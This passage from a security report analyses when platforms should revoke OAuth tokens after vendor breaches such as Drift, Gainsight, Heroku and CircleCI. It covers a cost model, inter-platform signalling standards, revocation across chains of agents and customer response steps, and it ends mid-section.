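If the tokens are safe, waiting costs nothing, but acting at once causes an outage that nobody needed. That has an expected cost of *(1 − p)·c·T*. Acting at once is the cheaper choice when *p·h·D* is larger than *(1 − p)·c·T*, which can be rearranged as:

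*h > c × (1 − p)/p × T/D*

The rule is only an illustration, and no platform is known to use it, but two of its inputs can be given realistic values. The wider Salesloft cutoff lasted about 239 hours by the timestamps in Salesforce's notices, so 240 hours is a reasonable value for *T*. For *D*, 24 hours is optimistic. Gainsight's customers waited about 495 hours from the first reported failures until Salesforce approved a reconnection. The table shows how large the hourly loss from theft must be, as a multiple of *c*, for acting at once to result in a smaller total loss.

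| Length of the outage | If theft is unlikely (p = 0.3) | If theft is very likely (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.3c | 0.11c |
| 240 hours, as for Salesloft's main product | 23c | 1.1c |
| 495 hours, as for Gainsight's main product | 48c | 2.3c |

If an outage costs a customer $1,000 an hour, a platform that puts the chance of theft at 30% should revoke the tokens at once only if a thief would do more than about $23,000 of damage an hour. If it puts the chance at 90%, that threshold falls to about $1,100 an hour.

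The length of a false alarm matters as much as its probability. If a platform could clear an innocent vendor in a day, it could justify acting on much weaker evidence. But clearing a vendor takes far longer than confirming a theft, because one suspicious request in a log can confirm a theft, while ruling one out requires searching everything. The rule leaves out this difference because it is written as if the platform will have a definite answer after *D* hours. A platform that has found nothing by then still doesn't know that the tokens are safe.

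### Heroku, April 2022

Heroku, a Salesforce-owned service for running web applications, went through a much longer cutoff three years before Drift. Its customers could connect Heroku to GitHub to deploy new code automatically. On 7 April 2022 an intruder downloaded the GitHub tokens Heroku stored for these customers, according to Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* (2022). GitHub noticed the misuse on 12 April and told Salesforce the next day.

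Heroku disabled one compromised employee account within three hours. It needed three more days to revoke all customers' tokens, finishing at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 16 April. It had announced the revocation on its public status page about 20 hours earlier, which gave any thief who read the page time to use the remaining tokens. Heroku says it found no activity by the intruder after 14 April, so the warning probably did no harm.

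The revocation stopped customers from deploying code from GitHub through Heroku's dashboard. It also stopped Heroku from running automatic tests and creating review apps (temporary copies of an application for trying out a change). Applications already running stayed up. Heroku (2022) advised customers to send their code directly with a standard command or use another company's deployment service, and by 23 April was telling them not to wait for the integration to return. It had recommended CircleCI among other services, and an intruder copied CircleCI's stored tokens that December.

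Heroku restored the connection on 25 May, almost 39 days after the revocation. For an outage that long, the rule would require an hourly loss of about 91*c* at *p* = 0.3. But GitHub had traced the misuse to tokens issued to Heroku's app, so *p* was close to 1, where the rule favours acting at once however long the outage lasts. On this reasoning, the three-day delay gained Heroku's customers very little. They kept automatic deployment during those days, while someone may have been reading their code, and then lost it for as long as they would have anyway.

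### What the rule leaves out

A thief who copies data as fast as Klue's thieves did may finish within hours, after which revoking the tenant's token protects only data the customer adds later. If the thief needs only two hours to take everything of value, waiting 24 hours does no more damage than waiting two. Setting *D* to 2 instead of 24, with the same hourly loss, raises the threshold for a ten-day outage from 23*c* to 280*c* at *p* = 0.3. But a thief that fast probably does far more damage per hour, so *h* would rise too.

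That argument is weaker than it looks, because thieves don't take everything from everyone at once. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) reports that in the Heroku case, the attacker listed the organisations of most users of the affected apps, chose targets from that list, and downloaded some of the targets' private code. Most of those users still had something to lose when Heroku revoked their tokens.

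An attacker can also use stolen data to enter other systems. GitHub first noticed the campaign because someone used an Amazon key to enter the systems of npm, its service for distributing software packages. GitHub believes the attacker found the key in private npm code downloaded with a stolen token. The damage from an hour of access can therefore continue after revocation, which is a reason to set *h* higher than the value of the records themselves.

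The rule also treats all customers alike, although the same outage can be a nuisance to one and a serious problem for another. Suppose theft would cost each of two companies $50,000 an hour. One uses Salesloft mainly to phone buyers and loses $1,000 an hour without Salesforce. The other relies on its forecasts to close the quarter and loses $10,000 an hour. At *p* = 0.3 and a ten-day outage, an immediate cutoff is worthwhile only if theft would cost more than about 23 times as much per hour as the outage. That threshold is about $23,000 for the first company and over $230,000 for the second, so the first should want an immediate cutoff, the second would do better to wait, and a platform-wide decision can't suit both.

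Finally, the platform that decides whether to revoke access bears only part of the resulting harm. Salesforce acknowledged in its notice about Drift that the cutoff might cause disruption, but most of the disruption fell on its customers and on Salesloft. If Salesforce had waited and the thefts had continued, its own reputation would have suffered. A platform therefore has some reason to revoke more access than necessary and to restore it later than it should.

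GitHub's conduct in 2022 suggests that who suffers the breakage does affect the decision, though in the other direction. GitHub used the compromised apps itself, and on the evening it discovered the wider theft, it revoked the tokens that it and npm had issued to them. It asked Heroku and Travis CI, another affected vendor, to revoke everyone else's. GitHub could judge how badly an outage would affect its own work, but not that of thousands of other organisations. It also knew by then that the attacker had accessed npm's code, so its own risk was unusually clear.

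Even platforms that bear the consequences of an outage sometimes let it run long. Heroku cut its own connection to GitHub and kept it off for 39 days, while answering to its own customers for the disruption.

### CircleCI, January 2023

CircleCI found a way to replace tokens without disconnecting customers. The company automatically builds and tests its customers' software and holds tokens that give it access to their code on GitHub and Bitbucket. On 29 December 2022, one customer reported suspicious activity. CircleCI learned the next day that someone had stolen that customer's GitHub token. On 31 December, before it knew whether the theft had affected anyone else, it began replacing all its customers' GitHub tokens.

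Zuber (2023) told customers in *CircleCI security alert* that they could keep building software throughout. When replacing a token causes almost no outage, *c* is close to zero, and the rule favours acting even if theft is unlikely. CircleCI could therefore reasonably go from finding one stolen token to replacing every token in a day.

But the replacement was slow. It took from 31 December to 7 January because GitHub limits how many requests an app can send, even though GitHub had raised the limit. Atlassian, which owns Bitbucket, expired all of CircleCI's Bitbucket tokens in about three and a half hours, and users got new ones the next time they logged in.

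The early replacements also carried a risk, because the tokens CircleCI issued from 31 December went into systems it could not yet be sure were secure. CircleCI (2023) reports that the intruder got in through malware on an engineer's laptop. It did not cut off that engineer's access until 4 January, and finished replacing its production servers later that day. The last sign of the intruder dates from 22 December, so the new tokens may well have been safe. Even so, CircleCI told customers to assume that an intruder had read any secret they had stored before its clean-up, and vouched only for those entered after 5 January.

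Customers had also stored passwords and keys for other services in CircleCI's systems, and on the evening of 4 January it asked them to replace every one themselves. Some complained about the hour, and Zuber answered that the only good time to disclose a breach was as soon as possible. The UK's Ministry of Justice, whose teams use CircleCI to release software, did not finish the repair until 1 February. The Ministry's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records the repair time as 673 hours and 34 minutes, which is elapsed time rather than hours worked. By the time CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of intrusions into their other systems.

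### Measures short of a full cutoff

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens but allowed customers to reconnect. With this approach, each customer's outage lasts only until an administrator clicks through the consent screen again. If that takes four hours on average, the threshold at *p* = 0.3 drops to about 0.4*c*, so revoking on suspicion is nearly always worthwhile. But the rule also assumes that revocation ends the theft, which is wrong if the intruder can still read the vendor's token store, as may have happened with Drift.

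**Restricting source addresses.** Limiting an integration to the vendor's own IP addresses keeps it working and blocks anyone using a stolen token, unless they work through the vendor's servers. Clari/Salesloft told the companies whose software connected to Drift that genuine requests came only from a published list of IP addresses, and that they should investigate requests from any other address.

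Gainsight advised customers to set the restriction on the Salesforce profile, the set of permissions that a group of users shares, because an individual app's settings can relax a restriction set elsewhere. This is easiest if the integration has its own account and profile, since the restriction could otherwise lock out employees who share the profile. Gainsight gave its server addresses only to customers who opened a support ticket, so a customer who had not asked in advance would have lost time.

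Making an integration read-only would have helped little in the main cases, because the thieves were there to read data. It would also have stopped Salesloft from logging activities in Salesforce. Read-only access makes more sense where an intruder could do damage by changing things. Heroku, for example, warned that its stolen tokens might let the thief alter customers' code as well as copy it. It later reviewed how much access it requested from GitHub, according to its *Plans to Re-enable the GitHub Integration* (2022).

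A limit on how much the integration can read fits these thefts better. The largest known Klue export took nearly 7,000 requests, so stopping the app after a few hundred would have protected most of those records. Routine syncs of a few changed records could continue, although a customer loading its data for the first time would hit the limit. A limit reduces how much a thief can take each hour and gives the platform more time to investigate, but it doesn't justify leaving a stolen token active, because even one support ticket read within the limit may contain a working password.

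The platform can also revoke access tenant by tenant, cutting off only the customers whose data attackers have already misused, with no disruption for the rest. In the Gainsight case, victims missing from Salesforce's first list would have remained exposed under this approach.

Treating customers separately is more useful where their risks and costs differ. If the suspicious requests came from outside the vendor's IP addresses, a platform could cut off the integration for all customers except those that had already restricted it to those addresses. The exception would have to end as soon as anyone found signs of the intruder on the vendor's own servers.

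## Getting several platforms to revoke the same integration

When a platform cuts off an integration, other platforms are not automatically notified. In the Drift breach, Google revoked the Drift Email tokens eight days after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens.

The theft was not public for six of those eight days. It became public on 26 August 2025, and Google acted two days later. In November, Salesforce's cutoff of Gainsight became public almost immediately. By early 26 November, a little over six days after Salesforce acted, Gong, Zendesk and HubSpot had paused their own connections to Gainsight, and Google had disabled Gainsight's OAuth clients. Krempges doesn't date the individual pauses, so they may have happened sooner. He told customers that Zendesk, Gong and HubSpot had each acted independently.

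### How platforms hear about a breach

The vendor may contact its partners one at a time, as Gainsight did with Zendesk, HubSpot and Gong. A platform's security team may warn the vendor, threat researchers may publish an advisory, and reporters may spread it. None of this guarantees that the right person at another platform will hear in time, or that everyone will get the same facts.

Gainsight published 32 suspicious IP addresses on 23 November. In the comments under Krempges's post, a customer listed 16 of them that were missing from Salesforce's list, and a Gainsight employee replied that the company had found those in its own analysis. A platform that searched its logs using only Salesforce's list would have missed half of the addresses then known. By 1 December, Gainsight's list had grown to 44.

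The longer list also added four program names, and three of them, such as "Safari/537.36", appear in ordinary browser traffic. They look like one browser's signature split at the spaces. A platform that blocked each piece separately would have locked out many legitimate users.

A useful notice lets another platform act without writing back for details. It should contain:

- **The app's client ID on the recipient's platform.** The same integration normally has a different client ID on each platform, so Salesforce's ID for Drift means nothing to Google. Only the vendor is likely to have them all. If it cannot supply them, the callback domain is a rougher substitute.
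- **The times of the first and last known misuse, with a time zone.** One Gainsight customer complained that the company's timeline had none.
- **The addresses and program names seen in the malicious requests**, with a note on which of them also occur in normal traffic.
- **The types of credential exposed.** A platform can find OAuth tokens by client ID, but it needs the customers' help to find API keys.
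- **What the sender has already done and what it wants the recipient to do.** "We are investigating" gives another platform no reason to revoke anything.

### Shared Signals and CAEP

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenID Foundation standard for sending such warnings automatically. It defines how one company, the transmitter, sends signed security events to another, the receiver. The two set up a stream in advance. The transmitter either pushes each event to the receiver's web address or holds it until the receiver collects it. The receiver checks the signature against the transmitter's published key.

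A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines eight types of event. Three report that a session has been revoked, established or presented. The others report changes to a credential, to the details in a token, to the strength of a login, to a device's compliance with company rules, and to a risk level. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the final versions in September 2025, two weeks after the Drift shutdown, and promised "instant security coordination across all connected systems worldwide".

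A receiver does not have to act on an event. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each pair of companies decide whether an event is information or requires action. An early IETF draft of the message format defines events as statements of fact, "not commands issued between parties". A platform could therefore accept and record a warning about Drift but leave every token active without violating the standard.

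### Can a signal name a compromised app?

None of the eight CAEP events means "this OAuth client is compromised". The framework does, however, let a transmitter describe the subject of an event with several fields at once, and one of the optional fields is the application. Two platforms could combine that field with the risk-level event to send a warning about an integration. The essential part might look like this, with the event's name shortened:

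```
"sub_id": {
  "format": "complex",
  "application": { "format": "opaque", "id": "CLIENT_ID_AT_RECEIVER" }
},
"events": {
  "risk-level-change": {
    "principal": "APPLICATION",
    "current_level": "HIGH",
    "risk_reason": "TOKENS_STOLEN_FROM_VENDOR"
  }
}
```

The standard appears to allow this message, but the two platforms would have to agree beforehand on what it means and whose client ID it contains. They also couldn't count on other companies' software to support it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets minimum requirements for products that exchange these events, describes uses for revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not for the risk-level event.

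*OAuth Event Types 1.0*, a draft by Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues (2018), came closer. It proposed identifying a subject by client ID, and it included events for a disabled client and a changed client secret. But the platform would have sent these events to the client itself. Google could have told Salesloft that it had disabled Drift, but the draft did not provide for telling Slack. The draft still contained several "TODO" notes and was not among the three specifications the Foundation approved in 2025.

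There is little public evidence of deployment. Keycloak, an open-source login server, includes an experimental Shared Signals transmitter, and Google's Cross-Account Protection sends apps similar signals about individual users. No known published account of the Drift, Gainsight or Klue breach describes one platform automatically sending a signal to another.

### Global Token Revocation

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a web request that a company's identity provider (the service its employees log in through) or a security tool sends to a platform. The request identifies one user by email address or another identifier. The platform must revoke all that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also revoke the user's access tokens if it can.

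The request cannot specify an OAuth client, so it is a poor tool for removing one integration. If forty salespeople had connected their mailboxes to Drift, their employer would have to send forty requests, and each would also disconnect that person's other apps. The request would work much better for an integration with its own account, like the Drift connection user on Salesforce, because all of that account's tokens belong to the integration.

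Parecki also advises platforms to let each identity provider revoke tokens only for users in its own tenant. Under this sensible limit, a customer could use the request to protect itself on several platforms, but Salesforce could not use it to protect Google's customers.

A platform replies with a success code once it has begun to revoke the tokens, possibly before it finishes. Version 06 of Parecki's draft, published in February 2026, added an optional second message, a CAEP "session revoked" event, to confirm that revocation is complete. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which expired in August 2026 without a newer version.

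### Okta's case for IPSIE

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), published while Drift was still online, urged software makers to adopt the Interoperability Profile for Secure Identity in the Enterprise (IPSIE), which is meant to give business software a common security baseline. Okta argued that with two of IPSIE's controls, shared signals and token revocation, a compromised Drift token could have been "instantly revoked across all integrated applications".

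A Drift token for Salesforce did not work at Google, so there was no single token to revoke everywhere. Someone had to work out that the attackers had stolen different tokens for many platforms from the same store. On 20 August Salesloft was telling customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. An automatic signal sent that day would probably have repeated this mistake. An email to Google's security team could have cut the delay from eight days to one if it had said that every Drift token was suspect.

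Okta also has a commercial interest in identity standards, since it sells login systems and helped start the IPSIE effort. Okta says it was protected from the stolen Drift token by an older, simpler control, a rule on its Salesforce tenant that rejected connections from unapproved IP addresses. South recommends profiles such as IPSIE for AI agents too, but acknowledges that current OAuth systems may fall short when an agent works across several organisations.

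| Standard or proposal | Who sends what to whom | What identifies the subject | Can it name an OAuth client? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Signals with CAEP | A transmitter sends a signed event to a receiver | User, device, session, application, tenant or group | Yes, in the application field, but no event reports a compromised client | Experimental transmitter in Keycloak |
| OAuth Event Types (2018 draft) | A platform notifies the client it has disabled | Client ID | Yes | None known |
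| Global Token Revocation (expired draft) | An identity provider or security tool asks a platform to revoke tokens | One user | No | None known in a vendor breach |
| IPSIE | Depends on the standards it adopts | Depends on the standards it adopts | Only if those standards can | None known in a vendor breach |

### Proposals for chains of agents

The problem is harder when an agent passes its permissions on to other agents. Suppose a planning agent and a billing agent both authorize the same research agent, which another company runs. If the planning agent withdraws its permission, the research agent should keep working for the billing agent. If both withdraw, it should stop, along with any agent that relied entirely on it for permissions.

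Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for this. They draw the permissions as a graph *G*, in which each arrow is one agent's authorization of another. When someone withdraws a set of arrows *R*, the agents that should lose access are

*reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)*

Here *reach* means the set of agents whose authority traces back to a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "without". An agent therefore loses access only if every route to it includes a withdrawn arrow.

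VERA's software library and checking tool were tested on 500 runs of workflows made with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another authorization, VERA preserved the agent's access, while a simpler method that revokes everything downstream cut it off. A method that follows permissions only within one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where the effect crossed into another organization. The organizations were labels in controlled workflows, so the test checks the logic but not whether real companies would cooperate.

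Mass revocation can miss agents if a system handles each withdrawal separately. When the system processes the planner's withdrawal, it may find that billing still authorizes the research agent, and when it processes billing's withdrawal, it may find that the planner still does, so it revokes nothing. Handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of almost 40,000 randomly generated batches.

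Using VERA to withdraw one permission at a time is a poor response to a breached vendor, because the compromised agent could keep its access through a second authorization. Liu and colleagues note that revoking everything an agent holds suits a stolen key. A platform could get that effect by withdrawing all the permissions that lead to the agent in one batch. But only the party that granted a permission can sign its withdrawal, so each platform would still have to act for itself. VERA does not cover how the withdrawals reach other companies.

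*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested the delivery step. Keycloak sent a revocation event to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways that controlled agents' access to tools. The researchers then blocked one receiver from passing the event on. That receiver still replied that it had accepted the event, and it stored the event correctly, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. With the block removed, the gateways refused every call.

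The 50% failure rate results from blocking half the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults happen. But it shows that a platform's acknowledgement of a warning is weak evidence that the platform has revoked anyone's access. The same paper describes other recent proposals for agents, including signed notices that the sender repeats until they arrive, public logs of revocations, and credentials that expire unless they are renewed regularly.

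### Should platforms act on a signal automatically?

The standards protect fairly well against forged alerts from outsiders. Shared Signals events are signed, and Parecki recommends credentials that expire after five minutes and work at only one address. Neither measure helps if an intruder takes over a legitimate sender. Parecki expects the resulting burst of revocations to stand out in the logs, but a genuine mass revocation would look much the same, and users would already have lost access by the time the burst appeared there.

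An honest sender can also cause a wide outage by describing the subject too loosely. The OpenID Foundation's *Clarification for subject matching criteria* (2025) restates the framework's rule that two descriptions match if each field is identical in both or missing from one of them. Suppose a platform receives an event revoking all sessions for the application "Drift", but its record of an employee's laptop session lists only the user and the tenant. Under a literal reading of the rule, the session matches because its application field is missing, and the platform would log the employee out. The OpenID Foundation's *Provide Guidance and Examples for Edge Cases in Complex Subject Matching* (2025) separately warns that different companies could apply the rules inconsistently.

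Tulshibagwale and colleagues provide a partial safeguard. A transmitter can mark the application field as critical, and a receiver that cannot process a critical field must discard the whole event. This prevents a receiver from ignoring the word "Drift" and revoking everything else the event describes. However, a receiver that discards the event takes no action, so someone has to follow up by other means.

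An accurate alarm may not justify the same action on every platform. Suppose Salesforce estimates a 60% chance that an integration's tokens are stolen, and Google estimates a 70% chance that, if so, its own tokens were in the same store. The chance that Google's tokens are stolen is then 42%. The earlier rule for weighing theft against breakage multiplies the harm from an outage by *(1 − p)/p*, where *p* is the chance of theft. That factor is about 0.67 at 60% and 1.38 at 42%, so if an outage would do the same harm on both platforms, Google would need to expect about twice as much hourly damage from theft as Salesforce to justify an immediate cutoff.

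Repeated alarms are also not always independent confirmation of a breach. After Salesforce disabled Gainsight's apps, four other companies cut or paused their connections. Google did so "out of an abundance of caution", according to Krempges, and the others may have been reacting to the same Salesforce advisory. If platforms cut off an integration whenever two others have done so, one mistaken alarm could spread to all of them. The sender of a signal should therefore state whether it saw misuse on its own platform or is passing on someone else's report.

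Liability is less settled. A vendor that lost business because of a false alarm might sue the platform that sent it, and customers might sue a platform that ignored a true one. Supporters of shared signals can argue that the receiver makes its own decision, and that platforms such as Google already reserve the right to disable an app without liability. These arguments protect the receiver from the vendor better than they protect the sender. Platforms would probably want a contract covering warnings sent in good faith before connecting their systems.

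These objections are good reasons not to let one company's signal disable an app everywhere, but other platforms still need to learn of a theft before it reaches the news. A platform could respond to a signal in stages. It could immediately alert its security team, block new consents for the app and search its logs for the reported addresses. It could then revoke the app's tokens once it finds misuse on its own systems or the vendor confirms that the intruder reached the shared token store. If neither happens within a few hours, a person should decide whether to revoke them, because a vendor that does not yet know how the intruder got in cannot rule out that the other platforms' tokens were also stolen.

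## What each customer has to do in its own accounts

A customer does not have to wait for its platforms to agree before cutting off a breached vendor. Its administrators can remove the integration from every account the company owns. Some of the work only they can do, because neither the vendor nor the platform is likely to know which other systems share a pasted API key or which old support tickets contain passwords.

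### The procedure, in order

Once the company has listed the exposed grants, its administrators can work through five steps:

1. Save the evidence. Export the request logs and sign-in history for the integration's account, and copy each platform's list of the app's grants, with users, permissions and dates of last use.
2. Revoke the app's tokens and block the app on every connected platform. Disable the integration's own user account, if it has one.
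3. Delete every API key that anyone gave the vendor, at the service that issued it. Other systems that share the key will need a new one, but the vendor should not get it yet.
4. Search the saved logs for everything the integration's account did during the possible theft, and for requests from addresses the vendor does not use.
5. Work out which records the thief copied, search them for passwords and keys, and replace those too.

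Each customer should save the evidence before revoking access, because revocation can remove some of it. For example, when a company deletes its members' tokens in bulk on GitHub, the tokens disappear from its settings pages, so it should export the list first. According to FINRA's Gainsight alert, Salesforce confirmed that its logs remain intact after revocation. Saving the evidence should therefore delay revocation by only minutes. If the thief is still copying data, the administrator should revoke access first and then export whatever remains.

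A platform's own revocation covers only that platform, so it is not enough. A platform may also disable an app without revoking its tokens, and those tokens might work again once the platform lifts the block. An administrator can prevent this by revoking the tokens separately.

The customer's systems may also hold keys to the vendor's. Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident* told Gainsight's customers to replace their Amazon S3 storage keys and reset their Gainsight passwords.

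Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to search their logs for any activity from the Tor network, not only from the listed Tor addresses. They also suggested opening a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries the thieves had run.

Each customer should start its log search before the first published date of misuse. For the Gainsight theft, FINRA told firms to check Salesforce logs from 23 October to 20 November 2025. But Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, written by its chief technology officer, reports that the thieves tested about 250 tokens on 22 October. A difference in time zones may explain the gap, but a firm that followed FINRA's dates exactly could have missed the test.

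### A regulator's checklist

FINRA published a similar list for brokerage firms after the Klue breach in June 2026. FINRA recommended that they:

- find out whether they or any of their critical vendors used Klue Battlecards;
- give their technical staff the suspicious addresses and have them search the logs for those addresses, unusual token use and rapid bulk queries;
- revoke and rotate the OAuth tokens for Klue's integrations immediately;
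- end any active Klue sessions;
- watch for extortion emails, some of them from a sender using the name "mr bean".

The alert created no new legal duties, though a firm could use it to revise its own procedures.

Asking about vendors is a useful addition to the five steps, because a brokerage that never used Klue could still lose data through a supplier that did. The warning about extortion emails is also useful, since employees may receive them before their security team knows of a theft.

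Revoking the token is urgent, but giving the vendor a new one can wait. Rotating a token means replacing it, so a firm that took the instruction to "revoke and rotate" literally would reconnect to Klue at once, as Salesloft had asked Drift's customers to do the year before.

FINRA's Klue list also leaves out saving logs, replacing API keys and searching the stolen records for secrets, although the same alert reports that the thieves took support cases. A firm that followed only the Klue list could disconnect the app and still leave the thieves with working passwords.

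### How Cloudflare responded to the Drift theft

Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of its response. The thieves used a stolen Drift credential to enter its Salesforce tenant late on 12 August. Over the next few days, they counted records, looked at how support staff handled cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they switched to a new address, exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

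Salesloft gave public notice of the revocation, but Cloudflare had no indication that the notice concerned its data until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on Saturday 23 August. Cloudflare took the containment steps they recommended and, after learning more, began its own full investigation on Monday 25 August. An administrator who had asked on 20 August why Drift had lost its connection might have started responding several days earlier.

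Cloudflare then disabled the Drift user account, revoked its client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from its systems. Salesloft had already revoked the Salesforce tokens, but Cloudflare wanted to rule out other ways back in, such as an old session or a compromised extension.

Cloudflare also disconnected every other third-party integration from Salesforce. Between 26 and 29 August it began reconnecting them one by one, with new secrets and stricter controls, and it arranged to replace the secrets every week. Cloudflare has not published how many integrations it disconnected or what stopped working as a result, so other companies cannot easily judge whether the precaution was worth the disruption. A company with fewer staff might reasonably start with the integrations whose credentials appear in the stolen records.

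To find out what the thieves could use, Cloudflare built tools to scan the stolen cases for text in the format of a Cloudflare credential and for high-entropy strings, which look random, as most machine-generated keys do. The scans found the 104 API tokens. Cloudflare replaced each one as soon as it turned up, but by then the thieves had held them for roughly nine to twelve days.

Cloudflare could replace only the tokens it had issued. If a customer had pasted an AWS key into a support ticket, only that customer could cancel it. Cloudflare formally notified affected customers by email and dashboard banners on 2 September, and told them to treat anything they had shared in a case as compromised. That was sixteen days after the export and ten days after Cloudflare learned of it. A warning sent before the scan was finished would have given customers more time to replace exposed keys.

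### Secrets in the stolen records

Keys found in support tickets stay valid after every platform has revoked the app. Thieves can use them for a second wave of break-ins, and they may start early. Cloudflare recorded the first reconnaissance on 9 August, when the thieves tried to check whether an API token belonging to one of its customers still worked. They used TruffleHog, a free program that finds secrets in text and can test them, but the token was invalid.

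That test was three days before the thieves entered Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant, so they must have got the token elsewhere. Cloudflare suggests another Drift customer as one possible source. If so, the thieves were already testing secrets from one victim while still stealing from others.

Larsen and colleagues recommend that victims run TruffleHog on their own data and also search it for "AKIA", which finds the identifiers of long-lived AWS keys, and "snowflakecomputing.com", which finds references to Snowflake accounts. They also suggest searching for words such as "password" and "secret", and for the addresses of the company's own login pages. Automated scans work best on keys with a recognisable format. A password made of ordinary words may look like the rest of the sentence, so someone has to read the text around each match.

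The search should cover everything the thief could have read, including mail. Elastic scanned the one inbox that Drift Email had exposed and found a few messages containing credentials that might still have worked. It then warned the affected customers.

Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs call centres and other services for large businesses, may be a later victim of the Drift theft. It confirmed a breach in March 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, ShinyHunters, which had also claimed the Drift theft, told BleepingComputer that it had found Telus's Google Cloud credentials in the Drift data. TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach* reports that the group says it downloaded a database, searched it for more credentials and used those to reach other systems.

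Reporters saw samples of the stolen data, which supports the group's claim that it stole from Telus. The samples do not show how the group got in, and Telus has not confirmed the method. If the group's account of the break-in is true, a credential exposed in August 2025 remained valid long after every Drift token had stopped working.

### Did the Drift theft lead to the Gainsight theft?

ShinyHunters has made a similar claim about Gainsight, telling DataBreaches.net that it broke in using credentials stolen in the Salesloft attack, according to Hackread's *ShinyHunters Breach Gainsight Apps on Salesforce, Claim Data from 1000 Firms*.

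Some of the evidence is consistent with the same people having carried out the Drift and Gainsight thefts. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reports that Gainsight had confirmed it was a victim of the Drift campaign, so the Drift thieves may well have had some of its data. FINRA advised firms investigating the Gainsight theft to look for "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", the program name from the Drift thefts. But the match is weak evidence, because Google had published the name in August and anyone can give a program that name.

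A person or group claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant on 20 November 2025 and probably did have Gainsight tokens. The email included a file of 285 Salesforce tokens issued for Gainsight's integration. According to Obsidian Security, ShinyHunters claimed to have reached roughly 285 more Salesforce tenants through Gainsight.

The ages of those tokens make the claimed route doubtful. Mandiant found that the oldest dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023, about nineteen months before the Salesloft intrusion began. By late November 2025, only about 66 of them (roughly 23%) were still in Gainsight's systems, and the full set was not in its backups. Gainsight concludes that the file was a snapshot from around August 2023. A thief who used Drift data to enter Gainsight in the autumn of 2025 could not have copied the full set from its token store, and would presumably have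 taken newer tokens too.

The investigators could not determine where the tokens came from, and Gainsight acknowledges that they may have leaked from its own systems or from somewhere outside its control. Its logs went back only one year, too short to show a leak in 2023. But that year included the whole Drift campaign and the months after it, and Mandiant found no sign of an intruder. This is evidence against a break-in using Drift secrets, but it is not conclusive because the records probably had gaps. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* lists turning on logging for two data systems as an improvement.

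The Drift data could still have played a part. For example, the thieves might have found an old file of Gainsight tokens attached to a message or stored on another company's system. Nobody has published evidence of this, and ShinyHunters' record gives little reason to take its word. In September 2025 Larsen told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence tying the group to the Drift theft itself. Based on public evidence, the group may well have used the Gainsight tokens, but its account of how it got them is unproven and doesn't fit the dates well.

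Gainsight reports that the thieves "validated" about 250 of the old tokens in October 2025, which could mean that they tested 250 or that they found 250 still working. If 250 worked, Salesforce was still accepting more than 180 tokens that were no longer in Gainsight's store. Reconnecting an app may therefore leave an older token active, and a vendor can't revoke a token it no longer has. The customer's administrator should revoke every token listed for the app, including old ones and those that appear unused.

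### Revoking everything in one organisation

When administrators cannot tell which app or account an intruder is using, some platforms now let them cancel many credentials across the organisation at once. Buildkite, whose service builds and tests software automatically, added such a tool in 2026. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* says an administrator can use it to revoke all existing OAuth access and refresh tokens without contacting support. This includes the administrator's own access and connections made through Buildkite's command-line program or its remote MCP server. These integrations stay disconnected until users authorize them again.

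Users can reconnect a compromised app immediately after an administrator cuts it off, because the tool does not affect new authorizations. Buildkite records new OAuth authorizations in its audit log, so an administrator can at least watch for this.

GitHub has a more drastic tool for companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts. It deletes OAuth tokens and many other kinds of credential, working through the employees in batches. It may also delete any replacement an employee creates before it finishes. GitHub warns that recovering from bulk actions like this one could take months of work.

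GitHub's *Denying access to a previously approved OAuth app for your organization* explains how an owner who knows which app is compromised can block only that app from the organisation's data.

| Tool | What it cuts off | What it leaves working |
|---|---|---|
| Buildkite: revoke OAuth access | Existing OAuth access and refresh tokens for the organisation | Personal API tokens; tokens for the programs that run builds; browser sessions; OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token; access to other organisations |
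| GitHub: delete keys and tokens | Members' personal access tokens and SSH keys, and tokens that apps hold for individual members | Tokens that a GitHub App holds for the organisation as a whole; most deploy keys, which open a single repository; the temporary tokens that GitHub's own automation uses |
| GitHub: deny one OAuth app | That app's access to the organisation's data | Other apps, and any API key or personal token that someone gave the vendor |

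GitHub's bulk deletion is poorly suited to removing a breached vendor. Many vendors connect through a GitHub App, an integration that a company installs for the whole organisation, and bulk deletion does not revoke the installation's own tokens. An administrator could break most of the company's automation and still leave the vendor connected. The administrator has to suspend or uninstall the vendor's app to remove its access.

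## Checking that access has ended

Nobody has published whether any stolen Klue token still worked in the four days between Klue's revocation and Salesforce's cutoff in June 2026. Klue would have had good evidence if it had kept a few tokens and tried them against Salesforce.

A success code in reply to a revocation request doesn't confirm that access has ended, because it can also mean that the token was already invalid or that the change hasn't reached some servers yet. Parecki's draft for revoking all of one user's tokens allows a platform to report success without cancelling any access tokens, because some platforms have no practical way to cancel them.

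### What can outlive a revoked token

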